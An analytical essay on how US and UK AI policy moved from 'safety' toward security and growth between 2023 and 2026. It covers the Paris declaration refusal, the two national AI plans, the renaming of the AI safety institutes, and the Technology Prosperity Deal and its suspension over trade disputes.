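# The US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal and the shift from AI safety to security and growth

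## Why the United States and Britain did not sign the Paris declaration

In September 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. Two years earlier both governments had led an international effort on "AI safety", but by the time they signed the memorandum their ministers talked mostly about growth and national security. It is harder to establish how much their policies changed. An early public indication of the shift came at a summit in Paris in February 2025, where both governments declined to sign a declaration that most other major participants accepted.

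### Background

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, most of them American, build them. Nobody can predict everything a model will be able to do from its design, so developers and governments learn about dangerous abilities largely by testing.

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm, through deliberate misuse or by accident, and promised to study the risks together and develop policies in proportion to them. The declaration created no regulator and no legal duties.

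Both countries set up an AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit because governments had been relying on companies' own accounts of what their models could do. The British institute (AISI) would test frontier models itself. The American one, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency, would write testing guidelines and run evaluations. Days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, and three days later ordered a plan for American leadership in AI. The revocation ended the reporting requirement but did not close the American institute.

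Officials describe the dangers of AI in two ways. The safety framing treats AI systems as a possible source of harm, including accidents, bias and the risk that a very capable system escapes its operators' control. The security framing centres on hostile states, criminals, cyberattacks and weapons, including the risk that a terrorist uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon, and on protecting AI systems themselves. AISI worked on both from the beginning, according to Invezz's *Lockstep with US?*, and had a partial remit on misinformation and bias. Officials can therefore easily announce a change of emphasis that is hard to measure.

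### What the declaration contained

The Paris AI Action Summit met on 10 and 11 February 2025, with President Macron of France and Prime Minister Modi of India as hosts. Its closing text bears the title Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. In the copy that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, the signatories affirm six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
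- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without market concentration
- good effects on work and labour markets
- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet
- closer coordination of international governance

The declaration obliged its signatories to do very little. Queen Mary University of London's commentary *The UK in the AI regulation debate* describes them as committed to act on digital divides, market concentration and sustainability, but the declaration mostly uses verbs such as "recognize" and "affirm". The firmest items were projects: a platform and incubator for public interest AI, an observatory of AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on AI and jobs. The signatories also reaffirmed a promise from the United Nations' Global Digital Compact to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance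 and an international scientific panel.

The declaration had only one short paragraph on frontier AI. In it, the signatories commended the Bletchley summit and its successor in Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised further work on transparency and on risks to the integrity of information. They did not mention cyberattacks, weapons or loss of human control anywhere in the declaration, so refusing to sign it was a much smaller step away from AI safety than refusing to sign the Bletchley Declaration would have been. A government that cared only about catastrophic risk from frontier models would have had little reason to defend the text.

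Reports differ on how many signed. The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, sixty signatories in all, and Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) gave the same breakdown for the regulatory news service MLex. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* counted all sixty as countries. Two days after the summit, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gave the count as 61 countries plus the two unions. Late additions would explain the rise, since the French presidency had told Reuters that more countries might sign in the hours after the event (Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill).

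### Vance's speech and the American refusal

Vice President J.D. Vance opened his speech on 11 February by telling the delegates that he would talk about "AI opportunity" rather than safety, the theme that had given the Bletchley summit its name. According to the transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he made four promises: to keep American AI the world's gold standard, to avoid excessive regulation, to keep AI free of ideological bias, and to make it create jobs for American workers.

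In arguing against safety rules, Vance said that restricting AI now would favour companies already in the lead. He said those companies were very often the ones asking for regulation, so governments should ask whom it would benefit. He also argued that the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

Vance's speech is better remembered for its optimism, but it also framed AI as a security issue, and he was far more willing to talk about danger when it came from abroad. He warned that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He said the administration would protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and work with allies to keep adversaries from gaining threatening capabilities. In the closing passage, which appears in RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025),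 he briefly conceded that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", but said the focus now had to be on opportunity.

French President Emmanuel Macron also favoured cutting red tape, the German broadcaster DW reported, but he defended regulation, arguing that people would otherwise reject AI as unreliable. Both leaders wanted AI to grow rapidly but disagreed about whether rules would help.

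The United States never issued a formal statement linking Vance's speech to its refusal to sign the declaration. Reuters reported on the day that it had given no immediate explanation, and the Law Gazette, a British legal weekly, wrote that it had declined to set out its reasons. According to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration*, American officials reportedly disliked some of the wording, including "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable". Invezz attributed the refusal to a wish to avoid excessive regulation, and added that many observers thought the references to inclusion and digital divides had ruled out an American signature from the start. These accounts are consistent with Vance's speech, but they remain inference.

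### Britain's reasons

Britain gave an explanation that hardly changed for five months. A government spokesperson told the BBC that ministers "agreed with much of" the declaration but found that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. On the same day, Downing Street, the prime minister's office, said the text did not reflect British policy "on opportunity and security". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reports that statement and quotes the spokesman insisting that Britain had always wanted safety "baked into AI from the outset". The government was therefore still using the language of safety when it turned the declaration down, though later that week it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

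Members of Parliament and peers asked for a more exact explanation. In a written answer on 7 March, the AI minister, Feryal Clark, said Britain had worked hard to agree wording that balanced opportunity with security (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In April the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted removed, and the science minister, Lord Vallance, offered to write with the precise details (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025). In July Baroness Twycross, the minister for gambling and heritage, wrote to another peer, Lord Effingham, on the same subject. Her letter repeated the February explanation almost word for word and did not identify any passage the government had objected to (Twycross, 2025).

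The complaint about governance fits the text. The signatories called for dialogues, "global reflection" and less duplication between existing bodies, but left open who would do what. The complaint about national security is harder to match. The version in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) has a note limiting the statement to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits. Britain had hosted the first of those summits, so it could hardly object to the absence of military matters. It had better grounds to object to the absence of cyberattacks and home-made biological weapons. The Bletchley signatories had singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern, and the Paris signatories left both out. If British officials meant this, they had a valid point, though it is odd that no minister made it explicitly.

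Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, told the BBC it was hard to tell what in the declaration the British government disagreed with. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact warned that Britain was risking its credibility as a leader on safe and ethical AI. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, approved of the refusal to sign, partly because it doubted that environmental responsibility could be reconciled with the industry's growing need for energy.

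That last reading does not fit Britain's other actions in Paris. The BBC and Twycross both report that the government signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and on cybersecurity, so ministers presumably did not object to the word "sustainability".

### Whether the two refusals rested on the same reason

The two governments seem to have wanted opposite things on global governance. Britain complained that the declaration was unclear about it, while the Trump administration wanted less of it or none. The Law Gazette wrote that the two had refused to sign "apparently for contrary reasons". They also disagreed about sustainability, if press reports of American objections are right.

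Downing Street cited opportunity and security, which were also the two main themes of Vance's speech. The match on security is loose, since Vance talked about stolen chips and dependence on equipment from authoritarian states, while British ministers referred to an unspecified challenge that AI poses to national security. The mention of opportunity fits poorly with the claim that Britain refused because the text was too weak, because a government that wants firmer governance and tougher treatment of threats does not usually add that a declaration fails to reflect its position on opportunity. Britain probably had two complaints, one about vagueness and one about balance, and the second was close to Washington's.

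Many observers thought Britain's real reason was to stay close to the United States. Before Downing Street gave its explanation, LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) carried a Press Association report that Britain was "said to have followed the US", after reports that American officials had raised concerns about the wording. MLex mentioned speculation that London had sided with Washington to encourage further engagement. UKAI, which welcomed the decision, hoped it would preserve the chance to work closely with American partners. The timing encouraged such speculation. Trump had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the BBC understood that Britain would not retaliate immediately because it wanted to stay on good terms with his administration.

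"This isn't about the US," a Downing Street spokesman replied, saying the decision was about Britain's own national interest and the balance between opportunity and security.

No public document shows that Washington asked Britain to refuse, or that London waited to see what the Americans would do. Britain had tried to negotiate the wording, it signed two other Paris texts, and its worry about misuse matched work that AISI already did. These facts support its explanation for not signing, but its failure to name a passage it objected to weakens that explanation. Australia, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership with Britain and the United States, have much the same view of security threats as London does, yet they all signed even though the declaration did not address national security. The American position probably influenced British ministers,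 but the public record does not show how much.

### The Delhi declaration of February 2026

A year later both governments endorsed the declaration of the next summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists ninety countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. The countries listed include China, Russia and Iran.

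American policy had not softened in the meantime. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he credits Vance with trying to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity. He also complains that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Paris signatories had promised to start, maintains "a general atmosphere of fear". His remarks are the closest thing to an official account of the administration's objections to the Paris declaration, although he made them a year later and did not mention the declaration by name.

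The wording had changed instead. The Delhi declaration does not mention the UN Dialogue or use the word "governance". It also omits "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable", three of the words that had reportedly troubled American officials. In their place, it refers to respect for national sovereignty, wide adoption of AI and measures led by industry. The American trade publication MeriTalk judged that this framing fitted positions the administration already held. These differences in content look more important than the declaration's voluntary status. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington may accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation while it opposes formal governance structures, and the Delhi text uses the word "voluntary" ten times. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because the Paris declaration was not binding either.

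The Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safe" or "safety". In its section on secure and trusted AI, the endorsers recognise "the importance of security in AI systems" and take note of a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. Safety work still continued around the summit. Brookings notes that Britain released the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science by an international panel of experts, before the summit. It also notes that the American institute, under its new name, still convened an international network of its counterparts.

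Britain's endorsement of the Delhi text is harder to reconcile with what it said in 2025. The new text did no better on Britain's two objections to the Paris declaration, since it leaves out global governance and does not discuss the challenge that AI poses to national security. Britain's position on governance is defensible, because a government can consistently reject an unclear promise and accept a text that makes none. It is harder to defend endorsing a text with the same national security omission that had supposedly kept Britain from signing in Paris.

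The UK government's press release *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026) set out British ministers' aims for their trip to India, and focused mainly on growth, jobs and better public services. Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy also wanted "robust and fair safety standards" built in. The release lists Paris among the summits at which Britain had "consistently shaped the global agenda", but does not mention that Britain refused to sign the declaration there.

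## Growth and security in the two national AI plans

The US and UK national AI plans, both from 2025, are better evidence of the two governments' intentions than anything they signed or refused to sign at a summit, because the plans assign tasks to specific departments and, in Britain's case, set deadlines. In the same year, both governments renamed the institutes that test frontier models.

### Authors, structure and targets

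The British plan came first. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) presented its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) to Parliament in January. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped to organise the Bletchley summit, wrote the plan. Ministers had commissioned him within days of Labour's election victory in July 2024. They replied on 13 January in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*, they agreed to 47 of his 50 recommendations. They partly agreed to two more and were already consulting on the last, which concerned copyright.

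The White House followed in July 2025 with *America's AI Action Plan*. Its signatories were Kratsios, the science adviser; David Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. The plan is written for federal agencies and usually names the one that should lead each task. Kratsios expected the agencies to finish within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

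| | British plan and response | American plan |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Foundations, adoption, homegrown AI | Innovation, infrastructure, international diplomacy and security |
| Recommendations | 50, numbered | About 100, unnumbered, under 30 headings |
| Computing power | At least 20 times more public research capacity by 2030 | No numerical target |
| Data centres | "AI Growth Zones" with easier planning and power supply, the first at Culham (100 megawatts, rising to 500) | Exemptions from environmental review, use of federal land, a larger electricity grid |
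| Adoption | Pilots in public services, then national roll-out of those that work | Frontier language models for all federal staff whose work could benefit |

The British target for computing power covers only the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers for academics and small companies. Clifford assumed that by 2030 each pound spent on chips would buy eight times as much computation, so a twentyfold expansion might cost two and a half times as much. He also assumed that AI's computing needs would keep growing fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold over five years. On those assumptions, the expansion would keep British researchers in the field but would not give the country a frontier laboratory. Clifford expected private data centres to supply far more capacity than the state, and ministers counted over £25 billion of private investment in them since July 2024.

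Neither government set a numerical target for AI adoption, but Clifford offered an estimate that it could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030. A footnote in the UK government's online edition of the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* traces this figure to a report by the consultancy Public First on Google's impact in Britain. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee later used estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to calculate a range of possible gains after ten years. The top of that range was also £400 billion.

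DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* reported that the British government had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions.

The Labour government put growth at the centre of its AI policy before there was a Trump policy to copy. The British plan appeared a week before President Trump took office, and many of Clifford's footnotes give 15 October 2024, three weeks before the American election, as the day he consulted the source. Britain may still have followed Washington later. After the inauguration, ministers turned down the Paris declaration and renamed AISI.

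### Frontier risks and the testing institutes

The Americans wrote more about the dangers of frontier AI than the British did, which is surprising given the two governments' reputations. Clifford wanted the state to protect citizens from "the most significant risks" but did not describe them, and he judged investing too little to be much riskier than investing too much. In their response, ministers added one reference to "critical risks" from the next generation of the most powerful models.

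The White House covered frontier risks under a separate heading, warning that the most powerful systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. It reasoned that because American models lead the field, testing them gives an early view of what adversaries will have later. It also proposed one of the few firm obligations in either document, which would require federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both orders and customers. The government would enforce this requirement instead of relying on voluntary assurances.

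Elsewhere the White House admitted that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It called for a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control (keeping a system within set limits) and robustness against deliberate attack. It wanted this research because military commanders cannot rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict. The programme would also be useful to researchers who worry about loss of control, who want much the same work for a different reason. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, thought all three actions recommended under this heading were likely to help with frontier security.

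The two governments also asked different things of their institutes. Clifford wanted AISI to expand its research on testing models, on the foundations of safety and on society's resilience, and he described its success as a growing source of British influence abroad. The White House treated CAISI more as a technical service for the rest of the government. Its tasks included:

- testing American frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers
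- looking for hidden backdoors in foreign models
- checking Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points
- helping to write security standards for military and intelligence data centres
- helping other agencies to run their own tests and prepare for AI failures

Neither plan gave its institute the power to require a company to provide a model, so AISI and CAISI would both still depend on developers' consent.

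### Regulation and the promised British law

Clifford saw Britain's light regulation of AI as an advantage over stricter countries. He wanted every regulator to report each year on how it had helped innovation. If that did not work, he suggested that ministers consider a central body that could license trial products to operate outside their sector's normal rules. He did, however, ask the government to explain quickly how it would regulate frontier models, without damaging the trust AISI had built with developers.

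In the DSIT response, ministers also promised to consult on legislation covering the most powerful models and said they intended to make AISI a statutory body. They presented the legislation as good for growth as well as for protection, because it would give companies certainty.

The White House proposed nothing comparable. It told federal agencies to find and remove rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding where to spend discretionary AI funds, but accepted that states could pass "prudent laws" that were not unduly restrictive. Congress had recently dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws after opposition. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, left open whether an attempt by the executive branch would meet the same resistance.

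In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. AISI was relying on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that it will see a model before release or that anyone will act if it disagrees with a company about safety. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to obtain models, require incident reports or halt a deployment. A month earlier, Breese (2026) had written in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government wanted to lead on AI regulation but could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

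On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it acted, and that no country could pass such a law alone, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. He also opposed requiring independent testing by law before release, a few days after the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had called for such testing to become the norm. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

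There is some evidence on how much a law might reduce Britain's access to AI models. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which compared releases in Europe with those in the United States. Developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of models in Britain, which had no frontier law, and 11 per cent in the European Union, which has a comprehensive AI Act. That four-point gap is too small to suggest that a law would cut Britain off, although developers could more easily do without the British market than the European one.

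Smith focuses on a narrower power that the government sought in October 2026 through an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. An AI developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre relied on its model. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and impose sanctions if it refused, wherever it was based. Smith opposes the clause and may be reading it broadly. Even so, the amendment suggests that ministers found it easier to seek powers over AI developers on cybersecurity grounds than to introduce the law they had promised in 2025.

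### Domestic capability and full-stack exports

The plans differ most over who should build AI. Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker", and to have national champions at the frontier by the end of the decade. He did not expect investors alone to finance a challenger to the leading companies. He cited Japan's trade ministry in the 1960s, which had steered the country's industrial growth, as a model.

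His last recommendation, which ministers accepted, was to create a unit called UK Sovereign AI that could invest in companies directly or set up joint ventures with them. It could also offer sites for computing, access to valuable public data, help recruiting from abroad and contacts in the national security agencies. In return, the state would get a share of the profits and some influence over how the companies govern frontier AI.

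The White House wanted allies to buy American technology, arguing that countries that could not get it would turn to America's rivals. It proposed full-stack export, which means selling chips, models, software and applications abroad as one package, along with American technical standards. Groups of companies would submit proposals to the Commerce Department. After the department chose among them, bodies such as the Export-Import Bank would help arrange deals that met American security requirements.

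The offer required allies to follow American export controls and not to sell adversaries what American companies were barred from selling them. If allies made such sales, Washington would consider using tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to some goods made abroad with American technology.

A country that bought the whole package would be the AI taker that Clifford warned about. In practice the two strategies conflict less than their slogans do. Clifford did not think Britain needed to own all its computing power, and he welcomed foreign capital for data centres. He named DeepMind, which Google owns, as one of the "local AI winners". He also allowed for partnerships with companies already at the frontier, nearly all of which are American. In February 2025 the new Sovereign AI unit produced an agreement with Anthropic, a San Francisco developer, to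 explore using its models in public services. Britain can pursue a stake in frontier AI this way, but the result will be hard to describe as homegrown.

### The renaming of AISI and CAISI

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced AISI's new name and the Anthropic agreement at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the risks that the AI Security Institute would focus on: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

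According to the announcement, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But Kyle said that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Both statements could be true only if the institute had done little work on bias before.

Every risk in that list comes from people misusing AI. The press release did not mention loss of control, but Kyle (2025) addressed it ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee. He cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves", and wrote that the government must not ignore them. He added that other programmes in his department would deal with bias. Loss of control therefore stayed within the institute's remit.

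On 3 June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

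Most of CAISI's tasks would have been familiar to its staff. It would stay inside the Commerce Department's standards agency, make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for dangerous capabilities. The department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Loss of control fits that phrase badly, because much of the concern is about systems that do not yet exist. But the July plan then gave CAISI a part in the research programme on interpretability and control, so the focus on demonstrable risks did not exclude all related work.

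Kyle published a list of abandoned subjects, but Lutnick did not. The nearest American equivalent is the July plan's instruction to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the standards agency's general guide to AI risk. CSET pointed out that the guide does not specifically mention misinformation.

The US government gave CAISI, AISI's closest partner, one task with no British counterpart, which was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Five months earlier, British ministers had promised a law on frontier models, which would have applied mainly to American companies.

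Critics thought both changes involved more than names. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* connected the British change with the refusal in Paris, and reported that the institute would drop bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime. The claim about "the risks of AI" overstates the change, since work on biological weapons continued and Kyle's letter still included loss of control. AI Now, an American research institute, saw the link with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of frontier AI. Kyle described the laboratory's role as helping to assess dangerous scientific capabilities, which is testing rather than deployment. But on the same day he announced a commercial partnership with a company whose models AISI tests, and critics could fairly have asked how the government would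 keep the two relationships separate.

In the US, *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (Carvao, 2025) described the renaming as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, by MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a continuation of the institute's core mission. The Commerce Department's list of duties supports MacKenzie on testing, because CAISI kept its evaluations of weapons and cyber risks, and Carvao on purpose, because it now also had to promote American industry.

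Later events give more support to continuity in Britain. The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, defines its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which covers more than crime and hostile states. It still tests the newest American models, and Constantin reports that two OpenAI systems had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. In Washington, the US House of Representatives' draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (June 2026) would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in the same standards agency, with $20 million a year. Its testing agreements would be voluntary, and no level of government could use the information companies shared as a basis for regulating them.

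## What the Technology Prosperity Deal says about AI, and why it stalled

President Trump and Keir Starmer, then British prime minister, signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the prime minister's country house. Most of its AI chapter repeats ideas from the two national plans. Other chapters cover civil nuclear energy, quantum technology, and supporting matters such as research security and mobile networks. *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal*, by the transatlantic trade body BritishAmerican Business, counts 27 commitments in the memorandum. Eight concern AI, and only one of these is about the institutes that test frontier models.

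### Eight areas of AI cooperation

The table lists each area beside its closest match in the national plans, following the order of the full text (the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*).

| Area of cooperation on AI | Closest match in the national plans |
|---|---|
| Joint research programmes between science agencies, for example on cancer and fusion, with shared computing time | British: a larger AI Research Resource |
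| Faster science through AI, including automated laboratories | American: investment in automated laboratories |
| AI models for space missions, including the Moon and Mars | No close match |
| "Pro-innovation" policy and wider adoption | Both: removing rules (American), regulators' reports on helping innovation (British) |
| Exports of chips, data centres and models | American: full-stack export |
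| Secure AI infrastructure and new hardware | Both: secure military data centres (American), AI Growth Zones (British) |
| Skills for workers and citizens | Both: training measures |
| Partnership between CAISI and AISI | Both: the institutes' work on testing |

The exports clause is the most obvious borrowing from the White House. Both countries would promote its idea of full-stack export, although Britain has little of the stack to sell. Kratsios was more direct in the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, saying the United States was "exporting its world-class tech stack".

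The two governments left several parts of their national plans out of the memorandum, which contains less on frontier risk than either plan. It does not include Clifford's hope for British champions at the frontier or the law on frontier models that British ministers had promised in January. It also omits the American plan's warnings about chemical and biological weapons and its research programme on interpretability and control.

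In the AI chapter, the governments set no dates or quantities, which makes it hard to show that either has failed to deliver. The nuclear chapter is more specific, with aims to review reactor designs within two years and to stop relying on Russian fuel by the end of 2028.

The two governments refer to security often but never define it. The law firm Hogan Lovells argued in *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) that people think China threatens Western leadership in all the priority areas. It expected joint standards and research to help the two countries outpace China. The governments do not name China, but in the nuclear chapter they want to "beat strategic competitors to market dominance". If Hogan Lovells is right, security and growth were nearly the same aim.

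### The clause on CAISI and AISI

The governments intend to advance the institutes' partnership "towards a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". This wording makes innovation the goal and security a quality it should have. The governments then name three kinds of work.

One aim of the deal is to develop "best practices in metrology and standards development for AI models". Two laboratories can test the same model and get different results because they word the questions differently, allow different numbers of attempts or give the model different software tools. Specialists in metrology, the science of measurement, try to find and remove such differences, and standards bodies can then publish the agreed method. Both safety researchers and companies that want to prove their products are reliable need this work.

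Another is "improving understanding of the most advanced model capabilities", which is the closest the governments come to frontier testing. The phrase is broad enough to cover tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. But the clause does not mention risks, access to companies' models or pre-release testing. The word "evaluations" appears only in the chapter's introduction, where their purpose is to "enable adoption and advance our collective security".

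The governments also want the institutes to exchange staff. This is the most concrete of the three goals and probably the easiest, since it doesn't require agreement on what the tests are for.

The White House put the institutes first when it summarised the AI provisions for the public, so the clause's place at the end of the list is weak evidence that it was a low priority. The White House also claimed that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' partnership, but did not explain what the old focus was or why it needed to change.

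### Comparison with the 2024 testing agreement

The US and UK previously focused on AI safety. On 1 April 2024, Michelle Donelan, Rishi Sunak's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, signed a memorandum on testing advanced models. The UK government's announcement, *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024), contains the word "safety" 13 times, including once in the title. Raimondo promised work on "the full spectrum of risks", both to national security and to society more broadly.

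The AI chapter of the September 2025 memorandum does not contain the word "safety". The drafters did use the word in the nuclear chapter, which supports "the highest standards of safety, security and non-proliferation".

This count is decent evidence of how the two governments chose to present the deal. Both had removed "safety" from their institutes' names earlier that year, so the word's absence from the AI chapter is probably deliberate. The contrast also holds if we compare two announcements, because the White House's summary of the 2025 deal does not contain the word either.

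However, a word count is poor evidence of what the institutes do. The 2024 agreement dealt only with the institutes and their work, so its announcement repeated the word "safety", and three of the 13 uses are in the names of the institutes and the Bletchley summit. "Nuclear safety" is also a standard regulatory term that officials could hardly have avoided. Staff could run the same test under the heading of "safety" in 2024 and "capabilities" in 2025.

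The tasks themselves are a better guide. According to the official summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to:

- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods and infrastructure
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model
- collaborate on technical safety research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information across the breadth of their activities, within the limits of law and contracts

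The two governments also planned to work with other countries on international standards for safety testing. Of these plans, the 2025 clause clearly keeps the staff exchanges and, in a weaker form, the work on standards. It does not promise a joint test or information sharing, and it does not mention other countries. These omissions matter more than the missing word, because an outsider could have checked whether a joint test took place.

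Even so, the governments left the earlier commitments in place on paper. They wrote in the 2025 memorandum that they did not intend to "alter or affect any existing agreements", which would include the one from 2024.

### Legal status and company pledges

The 2025 memorandum creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither government to spend money. Cooperation has to fit within each country's existing laws. The text mostly describes what the governments "intend" to do, which is the usual wording for a non-binding agreement.

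Either government can end the arrangement by giving written notice. Cooperation would then stop on a date they agree on or, failing that, 180 days after the notice is delivered. The notice period offers little protection, since a government that wanted to stop cooperating sooner could do nothing.

The condition for starting has mattered far more. The memorandum becomes operative "alongside substantive progress being made to formalize and implement" the Economic Prosperity Deal, the trade arrangement of May 2025. The governments did not define substantive progress or name anyone to judge it. Either government could therefore hold back the AI work over a dispute about cars or beef, without giving notice or a reason related to AI.

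The investment most people associate with the deal is not in its text. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, mostly in AI infrastructure (Kirkwood (2026), *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*). Microsoft's share was £22 billion and Google's £5 billion, according to TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold*. The British government also advertised a figure of £150 billion for all American investment announced around the state visit, including £90 billion from the investment firm Blackstone (MPR News' *Trump and Starmer sign a tech deal before holding private talks* (2025)). Newspapers often wrongly called the memorandum itself a £31 billion or $40 billion deal. When Washington suspended the memorandum, the BBC understood that the companies' plans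 were unaffected, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns*. OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its British data-centre project, in April 2026.

### The suspension of December 2025

The United States used the start condition within three months. In early December it told the British government that it was pausing implementation, according to PYMNTS (2025), a payments news site summarising a New York Times report. British officials confirmed the pause on 16 December. In a post on X the same day, Kratsios cited Section III of the memorandum, which contains the start condition, and said the United States hoped to restart the work after Britain had made "substantial progress" on its "commitments" under the May trade deal (ITPro, *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*).

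Kratsios changed the condition slightly. The memorandum makes progress on the trade deal the responsibility of both governments, but in his version only Britain had to deliver it.

*US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025), a Reuters report in Free Malaysia Today, lists three American grievances, none of which concerns frontier AI: food standards, the Digital Services Tax and online safety rules.

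Britain had agreed in May to remove a 20 per cent tariff on American beef within an existing quota, TechInformed notes. British ministers insisted that this let in more beef without lowering British standards. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that American officials wanted more and complained about barriers to industrial goods as well as food.

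The Digital Services Tax takes 2 per cent of the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. Kirkwood explains that it applies only to companies with revenues above £500 million worldwide and £25 million from users in Britain. It has been in force since April 2020 and raises about £800 million a year. The British government reasoned that these companies create value in one country and pay tax on their profits in another. The first Trump administration argued that the tax discriminated against American companies and threatened to retaliate with tariffs.

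The remaining grievance was the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from illegal and harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, began enforcing the duties on illegal content in March 2025.

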